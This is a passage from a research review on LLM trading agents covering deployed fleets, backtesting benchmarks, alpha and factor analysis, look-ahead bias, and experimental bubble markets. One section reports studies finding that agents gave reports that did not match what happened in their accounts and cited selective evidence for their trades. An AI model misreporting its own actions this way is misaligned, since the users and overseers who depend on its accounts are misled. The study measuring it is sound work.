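Agents in the second fleet also favoured assets that had just risen. The assets they chose had moved an average of 1.37% in the direction of the agent's bet over the previous four hours, but showed no detectable gain over the next four. About 78% of new positions were bets on a rising price, compared with about 60% among human retail traders on the same exchange.

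Agents that use the same information can end up making the same trade. On 1 March, 1,544 of the first fleet's 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within one hour. They had no way to message each other, but each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that other agents saw. They also shared a model and much of their prompt, and the researchers couldn't tell how much each factor contributed. Over the 21 days, the average overlap between two agents' portfolios rose from 0.304 to 0.473, on a scale where 1 means they held exactly the same tokens.

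Even so, in 92.9% of trades, other agents were trading the same token in the opposite direction within the same five minutes. Since every agent used the same model, these differences came from their users' settings and strategies and from the agents' existing holdings.

A more capable model may not make better decisions. The group replayed 416 recorded situations with three frontier models and found no measurable difference in decision quality, though the replay covered only seven days and can't rule out small differences. The models did differ in consistency. When they had to make a trade and faced the same situation three times, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in 90% to 95%.

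### Setting the size: a worked example

A trader who wants every position to carry the same risk holds less of an asset whose price moves more. The usual measure of this movement is volatility, the standard deviation of returns. If *R* is the amount a trader is willing to lose in a typical move and σ is the volatility, then

position size = *R* / σ

Borrowing adds another risk. With 5× leverage, a trader puts up $1,000 of their own money, called margin, to hold a $5,000 position. A 20% fall in the price would wipe out the margin, so the exchange forcibly closes the position shortly before that point, which is called liquidation.

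Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 of the second fleet's positions into six equal groups by the asset's volatility over the previous 24 hours. The table compares the least and most volatile groups. The volatility, position size, leverage and liquidation rate come from their data, and the other rows are calculated from these.

| | Calmest group | Most volatile group |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility per hour | 0.308% | 1.752% |
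| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Gain or loss from a typical hourly move | $10.78 | $87.60 |
| Median leverage | 5× | 5× |
| Typical move over 24 hours | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| Price move that wipes out the margin | 20% | 20% |
| Liquidation rate | 0.7% | 4.3% |

About eight times as much money was at risk in a typical hour in the volatile group. To keep that risk at $10.78, an agent would have needed to hold about $615 ($10.78 / 0.01752) instead of $5,000.

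The leverage was also too high. The 24-hour figures are the hourly volatility multiplied by √24, which assumes that each hour's move is independent of the others. On that assumption, a 20% move is about 13 times a typical day's move in the calm group, but only 2.3 times in the volatile one. To be as far from liquidation as those in the calm group, agents in the volatile group would have needed leverage of 5 × 0.308/1.752, or about 0.9×, which means not borrowing.

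Median leverage was 5× in all six volatility groups, and agents tended to take larger positions in more volatile assets. The median return fell from −0.11% in the least volatile group to −0.98% in the most volatile. Returns still worsened with volatility when the researchers excluded liquidated positions.

Users also influenced these sizes. Leverage rose with the user's risk setting, and when users named a figure in their strategy, agents usually stayed close to it. The agents failed to adjust that figure to the market. Barton and colleagues saw something similar in tests of the first fleet, where agents treated the instruction "allocate up to 33%" as a target instead of a maximum.

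Working out how close they were to liquidation didn't make agents more careful. In 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, the second fleet's agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents that stated this distance chose the same position sizes as those that didn't, and 5.8% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% for the others. The researchers attribute the difference to agents with aggressive plans being more likely to mention the distance. Even so, the result resembles the gap in STOCKTAKE between diagnosing a problem and ordering the right amount of stock.

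Only 205 of the fleet's positions (3.2%) were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of its gross losses. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed momentum strategies, which buy what has recently risen, and had the highest setting for trading frequency. This group held about 11% of all positions, and roughly 18% of its positions were liquidated, compared with a little over 1% for everyone else. None of the 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting were liquidated. Real losses would probably have been worse, because the simulated exchange let prices move about twice as far before liquidating a position as the real one does.

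### Keeping track of cash and holdings

Programs can reject orders that break a rule. In AStockArena, agents couldn't spend more cash than they had, put more than half of the account into one stock, or sell shares on the day they bought them. These limits don't stop an allowed order based on a false belief, such as a mistaken belief about how much the agent already owns.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran eight checks, divided into three groups, on each agent's decisions. For each group, the table shows the share of decision points with trades where at least one check found a gap. A gap is either a confirmed error or a case where the records had too little detail to verify the decision.

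| Checks | What they compare | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution (four checks) | The agent's report, its orders and the exchange's responses with the actual change in holdings | 11.6% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Evidence (two checks) | The agent's reasons with the facts available at the time | 76.9% | 49.1% | 42.7% |
| Account and continuity (two checks) | Claims about the account with its records, and each trade with the agent's last one in the same stock | 53.1% | 0% | 0% |
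| Any of the eight | | 91.2% | 52.2% | 42.7% |

Across the 12 models that traded in the main test, 73.0% of decision points with trades had at least one gap. Haiku 4.5 had the highest overall rate and GPT-5.2 the lowest, while GPT-5.1 never traded. Qwen3 235B misreported its own actions most often. At 25.0% of its decision points with trades, its report didn't match what had happened in the account.

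GPT-6 Sol, which Liu and colleagues later tested on the same market data, made no errors in execution or in its claims about the account; its only gaps were in evidence. In a smaller test of ten past decisions, GPT-6 Astra also made no execution or account errors, but it left out key facts in two cases.

A trade with an evidence gap may still be sensible. In a typical case, the report justifies a purchase by citing revenue growth but omits large losses described in the same document. The model may have considered those losses without mentioning them. When Liu and colleagues replayed the main test without the trades that had evidence gaps, average returns rose by 8.86 percentage points. But removing the same number of purchases and sales at random raised returns by 5.32 points, and the difference between the two results could be due to chance.

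### Deciding when to get out

Agents can sell for bad reasons even when the relevant facts are in the prompt. The first fleet's market regularly eliminated the token with the lowest total value and compensated its holders. In a pre-launch test, the DOGPANTS token crashed during its elimination, and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding on could have paid more. The prompt described the crash before the compensation, and Barton and colleagues found that agents gave too much weight to whatever came first. When the researchers moved a sentence about trading fees from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of the agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%.

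Herding affected sales as well as purchases. On 3,878 occasions during the first fleet's 21 days, at least ten agents sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest of these, agents made 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sales.

The second fleet often failed to keep its gains. For 43.2% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, but almost half of these positions closed at a loss. Because the best time to exit is clear only in hindsight, Barton and colleagues also compared the agents' exits with a fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The rule improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Barton and colleagues tried 16 exit rules, and none made the fleet profitable.

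## Whether trading agents beat the market

Unlike DX Research Group's second fleet, some trading agents in other studies have made large profits. But a profit alone doesn't show that an agent trades well, because almost anyone who holds shares makes money when the market rises. Losing less than a falling market doesn't show it either, because an agent that keeps half its money in cash loses about half as much as the market even if it picks its shares at random.

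Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate skill from these effects using rta-bench-1, a test in which LLM agents trade through three past periods of the US stock market.

### Alpha and factor exposure

Wang used a standard tool of finance, a regression that splits a portfolio's daily return into parts:

*R* − *R*f = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + *e*

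Here *R* is the portfolio's return on one day, *R*f is the return on Treasury bills (short-term government debt with almost no risk), and *e* is whatever the formula leaves unexplained that day. The four factors are also daily returns:

- **Market:** SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, minus Treasury bills.
- **Size:** small companies minus SPY.
- **Growth:** the Nasdaq 100 index minus SPY.
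- **Momentum:** the third of the stocks that had recently risen most minus the third that had done worst.

The βs are the portfolio's factor exposures. With a market exposure of 0.5, a portfolio tends to gain 0.5% over Treasury bills when the market gains 1% over them. The intercept, α, is the average return after subtracting the return from these exposures. Investors can get the exposures cheaply from index funds, so only α is evidence that an agent picks stocks well.

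Suppose Treasury bills return 4% in a year and the market returns 12%. A portfolio with a market exposure of 0.5 and no other exposures should earn 4% + 0.5 × 8% = 8%. An agent with this portfolio that earns 8% has made a profit but has no alpha, while one that earns 11% has an alpha of 3%. If the market instead falls by 16%, the portfolio should return 4% + 0.5 × (−20%) = −6%. An agent that loses 6% has beaten the market by 10 percentage points but still has no alpha.

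### How long it takes to see skill

An estimated alpha also partly reflects luck. Its standard error measures how far luck typically moves it, and the estimate divided by the standard error is its *t*-statistic. Researchers usually call a result significant when *t* is above 2 or below −2, which happens by luck alone about one time in 20.

After about a year of trading, the median standard error in rta-bench-1 was 7.2% a year, so an agent would need an estimated alpha of more than 14% to reach significance. The standard error shrinks with the square root of time, to 7.2/√*T* after *T* years. For an agent with a true alpha of 2% a year, *t* is expected to reach 2 when

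2 / (7.2/√*T*) = 2, so *T* = 7.2² ≈ 52 years

Even after 52 years, the estimate would fall short of the threshold by chance about half the time. With a true alpha of 10%, it would take only about two years to reach the same odds.

Rerunning an agent shows how much its returns depend on luck. GPT-5.6 Luna traded the 2026 market six times without seeing company names. Five runs returned between 1.5% and 8.6%, but the sixth returned 16.1% and beat SPY's 12.1%. Someone who saw only the sixth run might have trusted the agent with money, even though that run's estimated alpha of 11.1% had a *t*-statistic of only 1.7.

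Across the whole test, two runs of the same model in the same period with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Reruns with the same seed differed by 5.4 points, so most of the variation between runs probably comes from randomness in the models' answers, though Wang also made small changes to the code between some runs.

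### Six models in three markets

The agents in rta-bench-1 started with $100,000 and could hold up to ten of 56 large US stocks. They decided what to trade after every fifth trading day, and their orders went through at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs. Named runs provided real company names and dates, while blind runs used aliases, day numbers and rescaled prices.

The models ranged from the small Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models, so the results don't cover the strongest models of November 2026. The table shows average returns in the blind runs.

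| | 2026 (rising) | 2022 (falling) | 2020 (crash and rebound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| SPY | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| All 56 stocks, equal amounts | 11.4% | −12.4% | 40.1% |
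| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

Every model trailed SPY in 2026 and lost less than SPY in 2022. Both results fit the agents' large cash holdings. On an average day, they had 57% of their money in stocks in 2026 and 44% in 2022.

The trend-following rule, which trades when a stock's moving averages cross, beat every agent in 2026 and 2020, but five of the six models lost less than the rule in 2022. The rule's 67.4% return in 2020 is partly due to hindsight, because the 56 stocks are today's largest companies and exclude those that have since shrunk or failed. The agents chose from the same favourable list, and five of the six models still trailed SPY that year.

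None of the 91 runs, blind or named, had a significant alpha, and the largest absolute *t* was 1.79. Because the standard errors are large, this is weak evidence against skill in any one run. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which includes almost no positive values. The true uncertainty may be somewhat greater, because all the runs share the same three markets. In the median run, the four exposures accounted for 78% of the return, with each part of the return measured by its absolute size.

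An agent could also add value by moving in and out of the market at the right times, which a regression with constant exposures measures poorly. In 2020 the agents' timing was bad. Stocks made up 69% of their portfolios when the market peaked on 19 February and 14% when it bottomed on 23 March. By the end of June prices had largely recovered, but the agents had raised their stock holdings to only 42% of their portfolios.

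Allowing short selling, a bet that a price will fall, didn't solve this. In a smaller experiment with three models, it raised returns by 9.0 points in 2022 but cut them by 14.4 points in 2020, because the models sold short after the crash. None of these models borrowed when the account allowed it, whereas the deployed agents had a median leverage of 5×.

### Comparing each trade with a random one

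A run produces one annual return but often more than a hundred trades, so the trades give more evidence about stock picking. Wang judged 9,101 purchases and sales by the stock's return over the next five trading days, counting a sale as a success if the stock then returned less than SPY. Half of the decisions succeeded, and the average result was −0.10%, which is not significantly different from zero.

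The next test compared each run with 1,000 random versions of it, each made by replacing the stock in every decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. An agent without skill should beat half of these versions on average, and the agents beat 54%. Seven of the 91 runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, when four or five would be expected at each end by chance.

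The agents also tended to sell too early. Stocks they sold beat SPY by 0.32% over the next five days. After 20 days, the stocks they had bought were ahead of SPY by 1.01% and those they had sold by 0.94%, so the choice between them had made almost no difference.

### Whether the news helped

The five models that traded regularly all preferred stocks with good news. But the news score in their prompts had almost no relation to a stock's return over the next five days. The rank correlation was 0.004, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

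Wang tested the value of news by removing the headlines from the prompts of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, or replacing them with headlines about other companies. Returns fell by 0.3 points without headlines and by 2.2 points with the wrong ones. Neither change was significant, though the experiment could have missed a benefit of a few points. When stocks they held had bad headlines, the agents sold 31.4% of them. They sold 31.2% of such stocks when Wang hid the headlines, so they were probably reacting to prices.

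Wang concludes that prices had mostly finished moving by the time the agents could trade, but the data are too noisy to be sure. For ten heavily covered companies in 2026, prices moved 0.40% relative to SPY in the first hour after earnings news and forecasts. A trader who acted an hour later would have gained another 0.41% after costs by the next day's close, though this gain was not statistically significant (*t* = 1.1). Across all 56 companies, the first-hour move was 0.54% and the later gain was 0.24%.

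News may also be more useful for predicting smaller companies' stock returns. Wang cites Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that a GPT model's scores of headlines predicted later returns, even for headlines published after the model's training cutoff, and that the relationship was stronger for small stocks.

### Headlines that arrive too early

A historical test can create a false profit by showing the agent information from after the decision, an error known as look-ahead. Suppose a share closes at $100 when the US stock market shuts at 16:00, the company announces strong earnings at 16:05, and the share opens at $104 the next morning. Many tests match headlines to prices by date alone, so an agent can read the announcement, buy at $100 and gain 4%, when a real trader would have to pay $104.

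Wang measured the effect with a simple rule: buy a stock for one day after its company beats expectations or raises its forecast, and sell it short after a miss or a cut. The results are in basis points (hundredths of a percent).

| | Headlines matched by date, bought at that day's close | Headlines shown when published, bought at the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | 32.0 | −6.7 |
| Trades on headlines from after the close | 103.0 | −8.3 |

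The same error didn't measurably help the LLM agents when they saw the evening's headlines early but still paid the next morning's price. Their returns fell by 1.4 points, which could be chance. The false profit comes from combining the early headline with the old price.

To detect such leaks, Wang replayed the models' recorded answers in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day was random. If the prompts up to that day changed, future information had leaked into them. In the 2026 runs, the first version of this check missed three of four kinds of planted leak because it never tested a day on which the agent made a decision. A revised version that tested decision days caught all 48 planted leaks.

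### Periods the model remembers

Future information can also come from a model's training data. All six models in rta-bench-1 have training cutoffs after 2022, so their training data may include how the 2020 and 2022 markets turned out. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how particular stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. It got the direction right 75% of the time, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

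This memory didn't clearly improve trading. Across 43 matched pairs, named runs earned 1.3 points more than blind ones, but their market exposure was also 0.21 higher.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable models on masked data. In its benchmark, KTD-Fin, ten models traded shares from the CSI300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to April 2026. The models made decisions daily and could look up prices and price-based indicators, but saw no news, company names or dates. To check the masking, the researchers had ten models try to identify the stocks and dates from the same data. The best attempt got both approximately right in 1.5% of cases.

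When stock names were not masked, models drew on what they already knew. One model justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling it a "liquor leader", although its only data were prices. It traded and lost 0.16% when given only stock names, but kept its money in cash when given only aliases.

Zhu and colleagues also measured stock-picking skill differently from Wang. For each day, they estimated the return common to all stocks and the returns of nine styles, such as momentum and volatility. They subtracted these from the portfolio's return and called the remainder selection alpha. Turnover in the table is roughly how many times a year an agent traded the value of its portfolio.

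| Model | Total return | Selection alpha, whole period | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | −0.7% | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | −14.9% | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | −4.7% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 0.2% | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | −7.4% | 44 |
| CSI300 index | 36.9% | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 21.9% | −13.7% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.3% | −38.5% | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.4% | −43.0% | 73 |
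| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9% | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8% | 85 |

Five of the ten models beat the index, but nine had negative selection alpha. The exception was Claude Opus 4.7, whose alpha of 0.2% is given without a standard error and is effectively zero. The returns are medians over several runs and the alphas are averages, so the two columns don't describe exactly the same runs.

Conventional machine-learning models did at least as well. The best of 18 trained on earlier price data earned 86.6%, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

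### Tests with more favourable results

Three benchmarks reported better results for LLM agents. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replayed market data from after the models' training cutoffs, to avoid periods the models might remember. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had models trade with simulated money at live prices, in stocks and on Polymarket, where people bet on events. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presented another live test, Agent Market Arena, which combined four agent designs with five models.

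The company Nof1 gave models real money to trade in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the aim as finding out whether a model can trade systematically "with minimal guidance".

| Test | Period in 2025 | Assets | Passive comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | 3 March to 30 June | 20 large US stocks | Equal amounts of all 20: 0.4% | 8 of 13 models earned more; returns from −2.8% to 2.5% |
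| LiveTradeBench, stocks | 18 August to 24 October | 15 US stocks | None in the main results | All 21 models gained, from 1.8% to 6.3% |
| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | 18 August to 24 October | Ten prediction markets | None in the main results | 17 of 21 models lost; returns from −57.6% to 20.5% |
| Agent Market Arena | 1 August to 30 September | Tesla, BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether, traded separately | Holding the same asset | 23 of 80 combinations of design, model and asset earned more |
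| Alpha Arena, season 1 | About two weeks, to 3 November | Cryptocurrencies | None in the final standings | 2 of 6 models gained |

StockBench's results are less negative than its summary, which says that most models "struggle to outperform" the passive portfolio. All 13 models had a smaller maximum fall than that portfolio. But the differences in returns were small compared with the effect of luck. Kimi-K2 beat the passive portfolio by 1.5 points, while the returns from its three runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. StockBench also left out trading costs, which would have reduced the returns of agents that could trade every day.

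LiveTradeBench also leaves out costs and has no passive comparison, so its stock gains could reflect a rising market. Yu and colleagues tested whether the agents' decisions contained timely information by recalculating returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. Delays lowered returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay slightly improved returns on stocks. They conclude that the agents were not guessing at random, but the stock results are weak evidence for this.

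Qian and colleagues' results don't support their claim that agents consistently outperformed buying and holding. Of the 23 combinations that did better, 16 traded BioMarin, which fell by 6.9%. None matched Tesla's gain of 46.9%. One design, HedgeFundAgent, produced identical results with all five models, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla and a 39.66% gain on Ether. The choice of model apparently didn't affect its trades, so its ten successes amount to two separate results. The formula for returns also omits trading costs.

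In Alpha Arena, six models each started with $10,000. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder shared: $12,231 for Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Together, they lost about 30% of their money. By these figures GPT-5 lost 59%, although Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a loss of 63%.

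Two weeks with one account per model is too little trading to rank the models, but the losses were real. Nof1 later began season 1.5 with US shares and $320,000, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. Gemini 3 Pro led after the first day with an average profit of just over $500.

### Gaps in the published evidence

Many earlier papers that reported profits also lack the information needed to judge those results. Xu, Wang and colleagues checked 18 papers for six problems in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (November 2026). None of the papers fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the assets, what trading cost, or how they chose the final version of the agent. Eleven of the 16 papers for which memory was relevant didn't address it at all.

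The sixth check was whether a paper reported results for at least two different market periods. Four papers passed according to the review's text, but six according to its table. Xu and colleagues chose the papers to cover a variety of designs, so these counts don't estimate how common the problems are in the field, and missing documentation doesn't prove that a result is wrong.

Two of their examples show how much these choices can matter. FinMem's developers chose the trading agent's risk setting by checking which one earned the most during the test itself. When other researchers reproduced another agent, TradingAgents, its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 0.43 to 0.22 after trading costs.

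### Where the results really conflict

Reports that agents beat the market are compatible with reports that they have no alpha, because an agent can beat an index through exposure or luck. KTD-Fin found both outperformance and no alpha in the same set of runs. StockBench, LiveTradeBench and Agent Market Arena didn't split returns into exposure and alpha, so the profits they report neither confirm nor contradict Wang's result.

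The findings on news also disagree less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues conclude that news helps, because Kimi-K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without it. But that drop is well within the variation between runs, and another model's return didn't change.

The test results conflict for falling markets. Agents lost less than the market in 2022 in rta-bench-1, but all the agents in StockBench did worse than the passive portfolio between January and April 2025. One possible reason is that prices fell slowly in 2022 but dropped sharply and partly recovered in April 2025. Agents that sold late and bought back late, as they did in 2020, would have missed the recovery. StockBench doesn't report how much cash its agents held, so this explanation is a guess.

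The studies disagree more about how much the model matters. Qian and colleagues found that the agent's design affected returns more than the model did, and in rta-bench-1 luck could explain much of the gap between models. But in KTD-Fin, selection alpha ranged from 0.2% to −77.8% even though every model had the same tools and instructions. The average was about −12% a year, far worse than the −2.3% in rta-bench-1.

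Trading frequency may explain part of this. KTD-Fin's agents made trading decisions daily instead of weekly, and the four with the worst selection alpha also traded the most. This suggests some models are consistently bad at trading, though none has shown consistent skill. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, or agents with private data or a trading signal of their own.

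## Whether models can predict what human investors will trade

An agent that could reliably predict what other people are about to buy could profit from trading even if it couldn't value companies. It could buy before they do, then sell to them once their orders have pushed up the price.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, used a laboratory market that makes this dependence explicit. Six players forecast the next price of a share, and a formula turns their forecasts into today's price:

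price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 comes from an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is also the share's value based on its dividends (3/0.05). But if five players keep forecasting 100 while the sixth sticks to 60, the price is about 92. The sixth player has valued the share correctly but misses the price by 32 and earns nothing, because the game pays only for forecasts that miss by less than 7.

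A trading intention is a person's plan to buy or sell a particular asset soon. Nobody can observe it directly, so an agent has to infer it from evidence such as the person's past trades and the stocks they look up. The agent must predict whether the person will trade and what they will buy or sell, and also explain why. The reason matters because it determines what the person will do if conditions change. If the price falls, someone who was selling because the stock seemed too expensive may stop, but someone who needs to pay the rent will sell at almost any price.

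### Predicting whether a person will trade

*Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and a companion paper by the same researchers, *Beyond Behavioral Accuracy* (2026), test most directly whether models can predict what human investors will trade. Both use data from eighty volunteers who traded US shares with virtual money at live prices for three months. The platform recorded their trades, their holdings, and the stocks and news they viewed.

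For each prediction, the model received only what was known when the market closed: a profile of the person's past behaviour, their last seven trading days of activity, their holdings and market data. It predicted whether the person would trade on the next trading day, whether they would buy, sell or do both, and which stocks they would trade, with up to five for buying and up to five for selling. The researchers then added the new day's records and repeated the process. This produced 1,239 predictions, one per person per day, and the person traded in 307 of these cases (24.8%).

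He and colleagues compared the models with a very simple rule: anyone who traded today will trade tomorrow, and anyone who didn't won't.

| Forecaster | All days predicted correctly | Trading days detected | Predicted trades that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.6% | 76.5% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.1% | 61.9% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.1% | 58.6% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.6% | 62.2% | 52.3% |
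| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.1% | 41.7% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.0% | 59.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.2% | 34.9% | 64.8% |
| Same as today | 79.8% | 51.8% | 60.9% |
| Never trades | 75.2% | 0% | |

No model reliably beat the simple rule. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest on overall accuracy, with eight fewer correct days than the rule, but only because it rarely predicted a trade. It missed almost two thirds of the days when people traded. GPT-5.6 Luna predicted trades on 26.6% of days, close to the true rate, but often picked the wrong days.

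A difference of eight days doesn't show that the rule is better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the models' prompts included the same recent trades, and the many other details about each person brought no measurable improvement.

### Direction, stocks and portfolios

Predicting the direction of trades was harder. Of the 307 trading days, 109 had only purchases, 71 had only sales and 127 had both. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got the direction right on 129 days, two more than it would have by always answering "both". This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because they first had to predict that the person would trade at all. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 235 of the days, and got the direction right on 55% of those. All the models did especially poorly on days with only sales, getting between three and six of the 71 right.

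The researchers tested the choice of stocks by checking whether the person traded at least one of the model's five picks. The best scores were 40.7% of days with purchases and 42.9% of days with sales. Some misses were unavoidable, because scoring counted only stocks on a list of candidates drawn from the person's holdings, recent trades and recently viewed stocks. On more than a quarter of buying days, that list contained nothing the person bought. For sales, it contained a correct answer on 91.9% of days. A model also scored zero if it had predicted no trade, which partly explains why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 22.9% for purchases.

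Errors in direction, stock and size can add up to a very different portfolio. The researchers simulated accounts that followed the model's predicted trades for three participants. Two accounts ended with returns within 2 percentage points of the real ones. The third lost 8.4% while the real participant gained 11.0%, even though the model had predicted the days this person traded about as well as it had for one of the other two. The researchers chose the three people for their complete records and set trade sizes using data from the whole period, so these cases don't show how common such gaps are.

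### What the predictions relied on

The researchers hid one kind of information at a time from a GPT-5.6 model to see which mattered. (The two papers report the same results, but the first attributes them to Luna and the second to Sol.) Hiding recent trades lowered the model's accuracy in predicting whether a person would trade by 23.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 33.0). Hiding holdings, browsing activity, market data or the long-term profile lowered it by at most 1.4 points. The model therefore seems to have relied on much the same pattern as the simple rule.

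The model's choice of stocks was less stable. Hiding any one kind of information changed more than half of its lists, though not necessarily for the worse. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since listing the same stocks in a different order counted as a change.

The third task was to explain the participants' decisions. Each participant rated one explanation that GPT-5.6 Sol had written for a prediction about them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.40 for how well the explanation matched their usual strategy, but only 2.43 for how well it matched their reasons for that particular decision. Only 12 of the 80 participants rated the match with their reasons a 4, and nobody rated it a 5. In one case, the model correctly noted that a participant had been adjusting positions in Walmart and Microsoft, but it attributed the sales to profit-taking, although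 nothing in the records established that motive.

Behaviour that signals an investor's intention to trade may not show what caused that intention. When participants began researching a stock they had previously only glanced at, the chance that they would trade it the next day rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. But a placebo test using later behaviour, which should have shown no effect, showed one of 5.1 points, which casts doubt on whether the research led to the trade. He and colleagues suggest that a growing intention to trade may produce both.

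The participants risked no money, and the study included no human forecasters for comparison. Some decisions may depend on unrecorded events, such as a conversation with a friend, so it's unclear how much better any forecaster could have done.

### Models and people in the same experimental market

Models that predict people poorly can still trade more sensibly than people do. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), the traders started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5% interest each round, and a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. After 30 rounds, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

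Human traders in such markets often push the price far above this value, and the price then crashes. The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model trading in each market. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, later ran a similar 20-round market with 14 models but no people. The table shows how far the price typically was from the value of 14, calculated as the square root of each study's mean squared error.

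| Traders | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| People (average price path) | 20.7 | |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | | 0.03 |

Every model in the table stayed closer to the true value than people did. Some still produced bubbles, though weaker than those people produced, and GPT-3.5's price kept rising without a crash. When Henning and colleagues mixed all six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs and formed a moderate bubble in the other.

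The models looked much less rational in the second study. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were several times further from 14 than in the first, although the prompt in Ouyang and Sui's appendix gives the value of a share as exactly 14. Differences in the prompts may explain this, or it may be chance, since the first study ran only three markets per model. Like many human investors, the models also expected recent price rises to continue and were more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid.

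Henning and colleagues also asked for price forecasts. On average, people's forecasts for the current round were 1.54 too low, while GPT-4o's were only 0.04 too low. But GPT-4o was forecasting a calm market made up of copies of itself, so its accuracy is little evidence that it could forecast a market of people.

### Newer models, and a market where some do worse than people

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in the forecasting market described earlier, which copies a 2008 experiment with human players. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three rounds. The human players produced bubbles in five of six markets.

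GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-7B-Think produced a bubble every time. The price averaged about seven times the true value with o3-mini, compared with about three and a half times with people. Seven other models, most of them smaller or older, never produced a bubble but made biased forecasts.

More reasoning didn't always prevent bubbles. Qwen3-14B produced them when it reasoned before answering, but not when the researchers switched its reasoning off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability to project an accelerating trend to produce a bubble, while the most capable models work out the asset's true value instead. This explanation fits their results, but they didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

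### How a rational trader can misjudge people

An agent can calculate from the dividend and the interest rate alone that a share is worth 14. To predict that people will bid the price up to 40, the agent has to know how they depart from that calculation. If it assumes that they make the same calculation, it will wrongly predict a price of 14.

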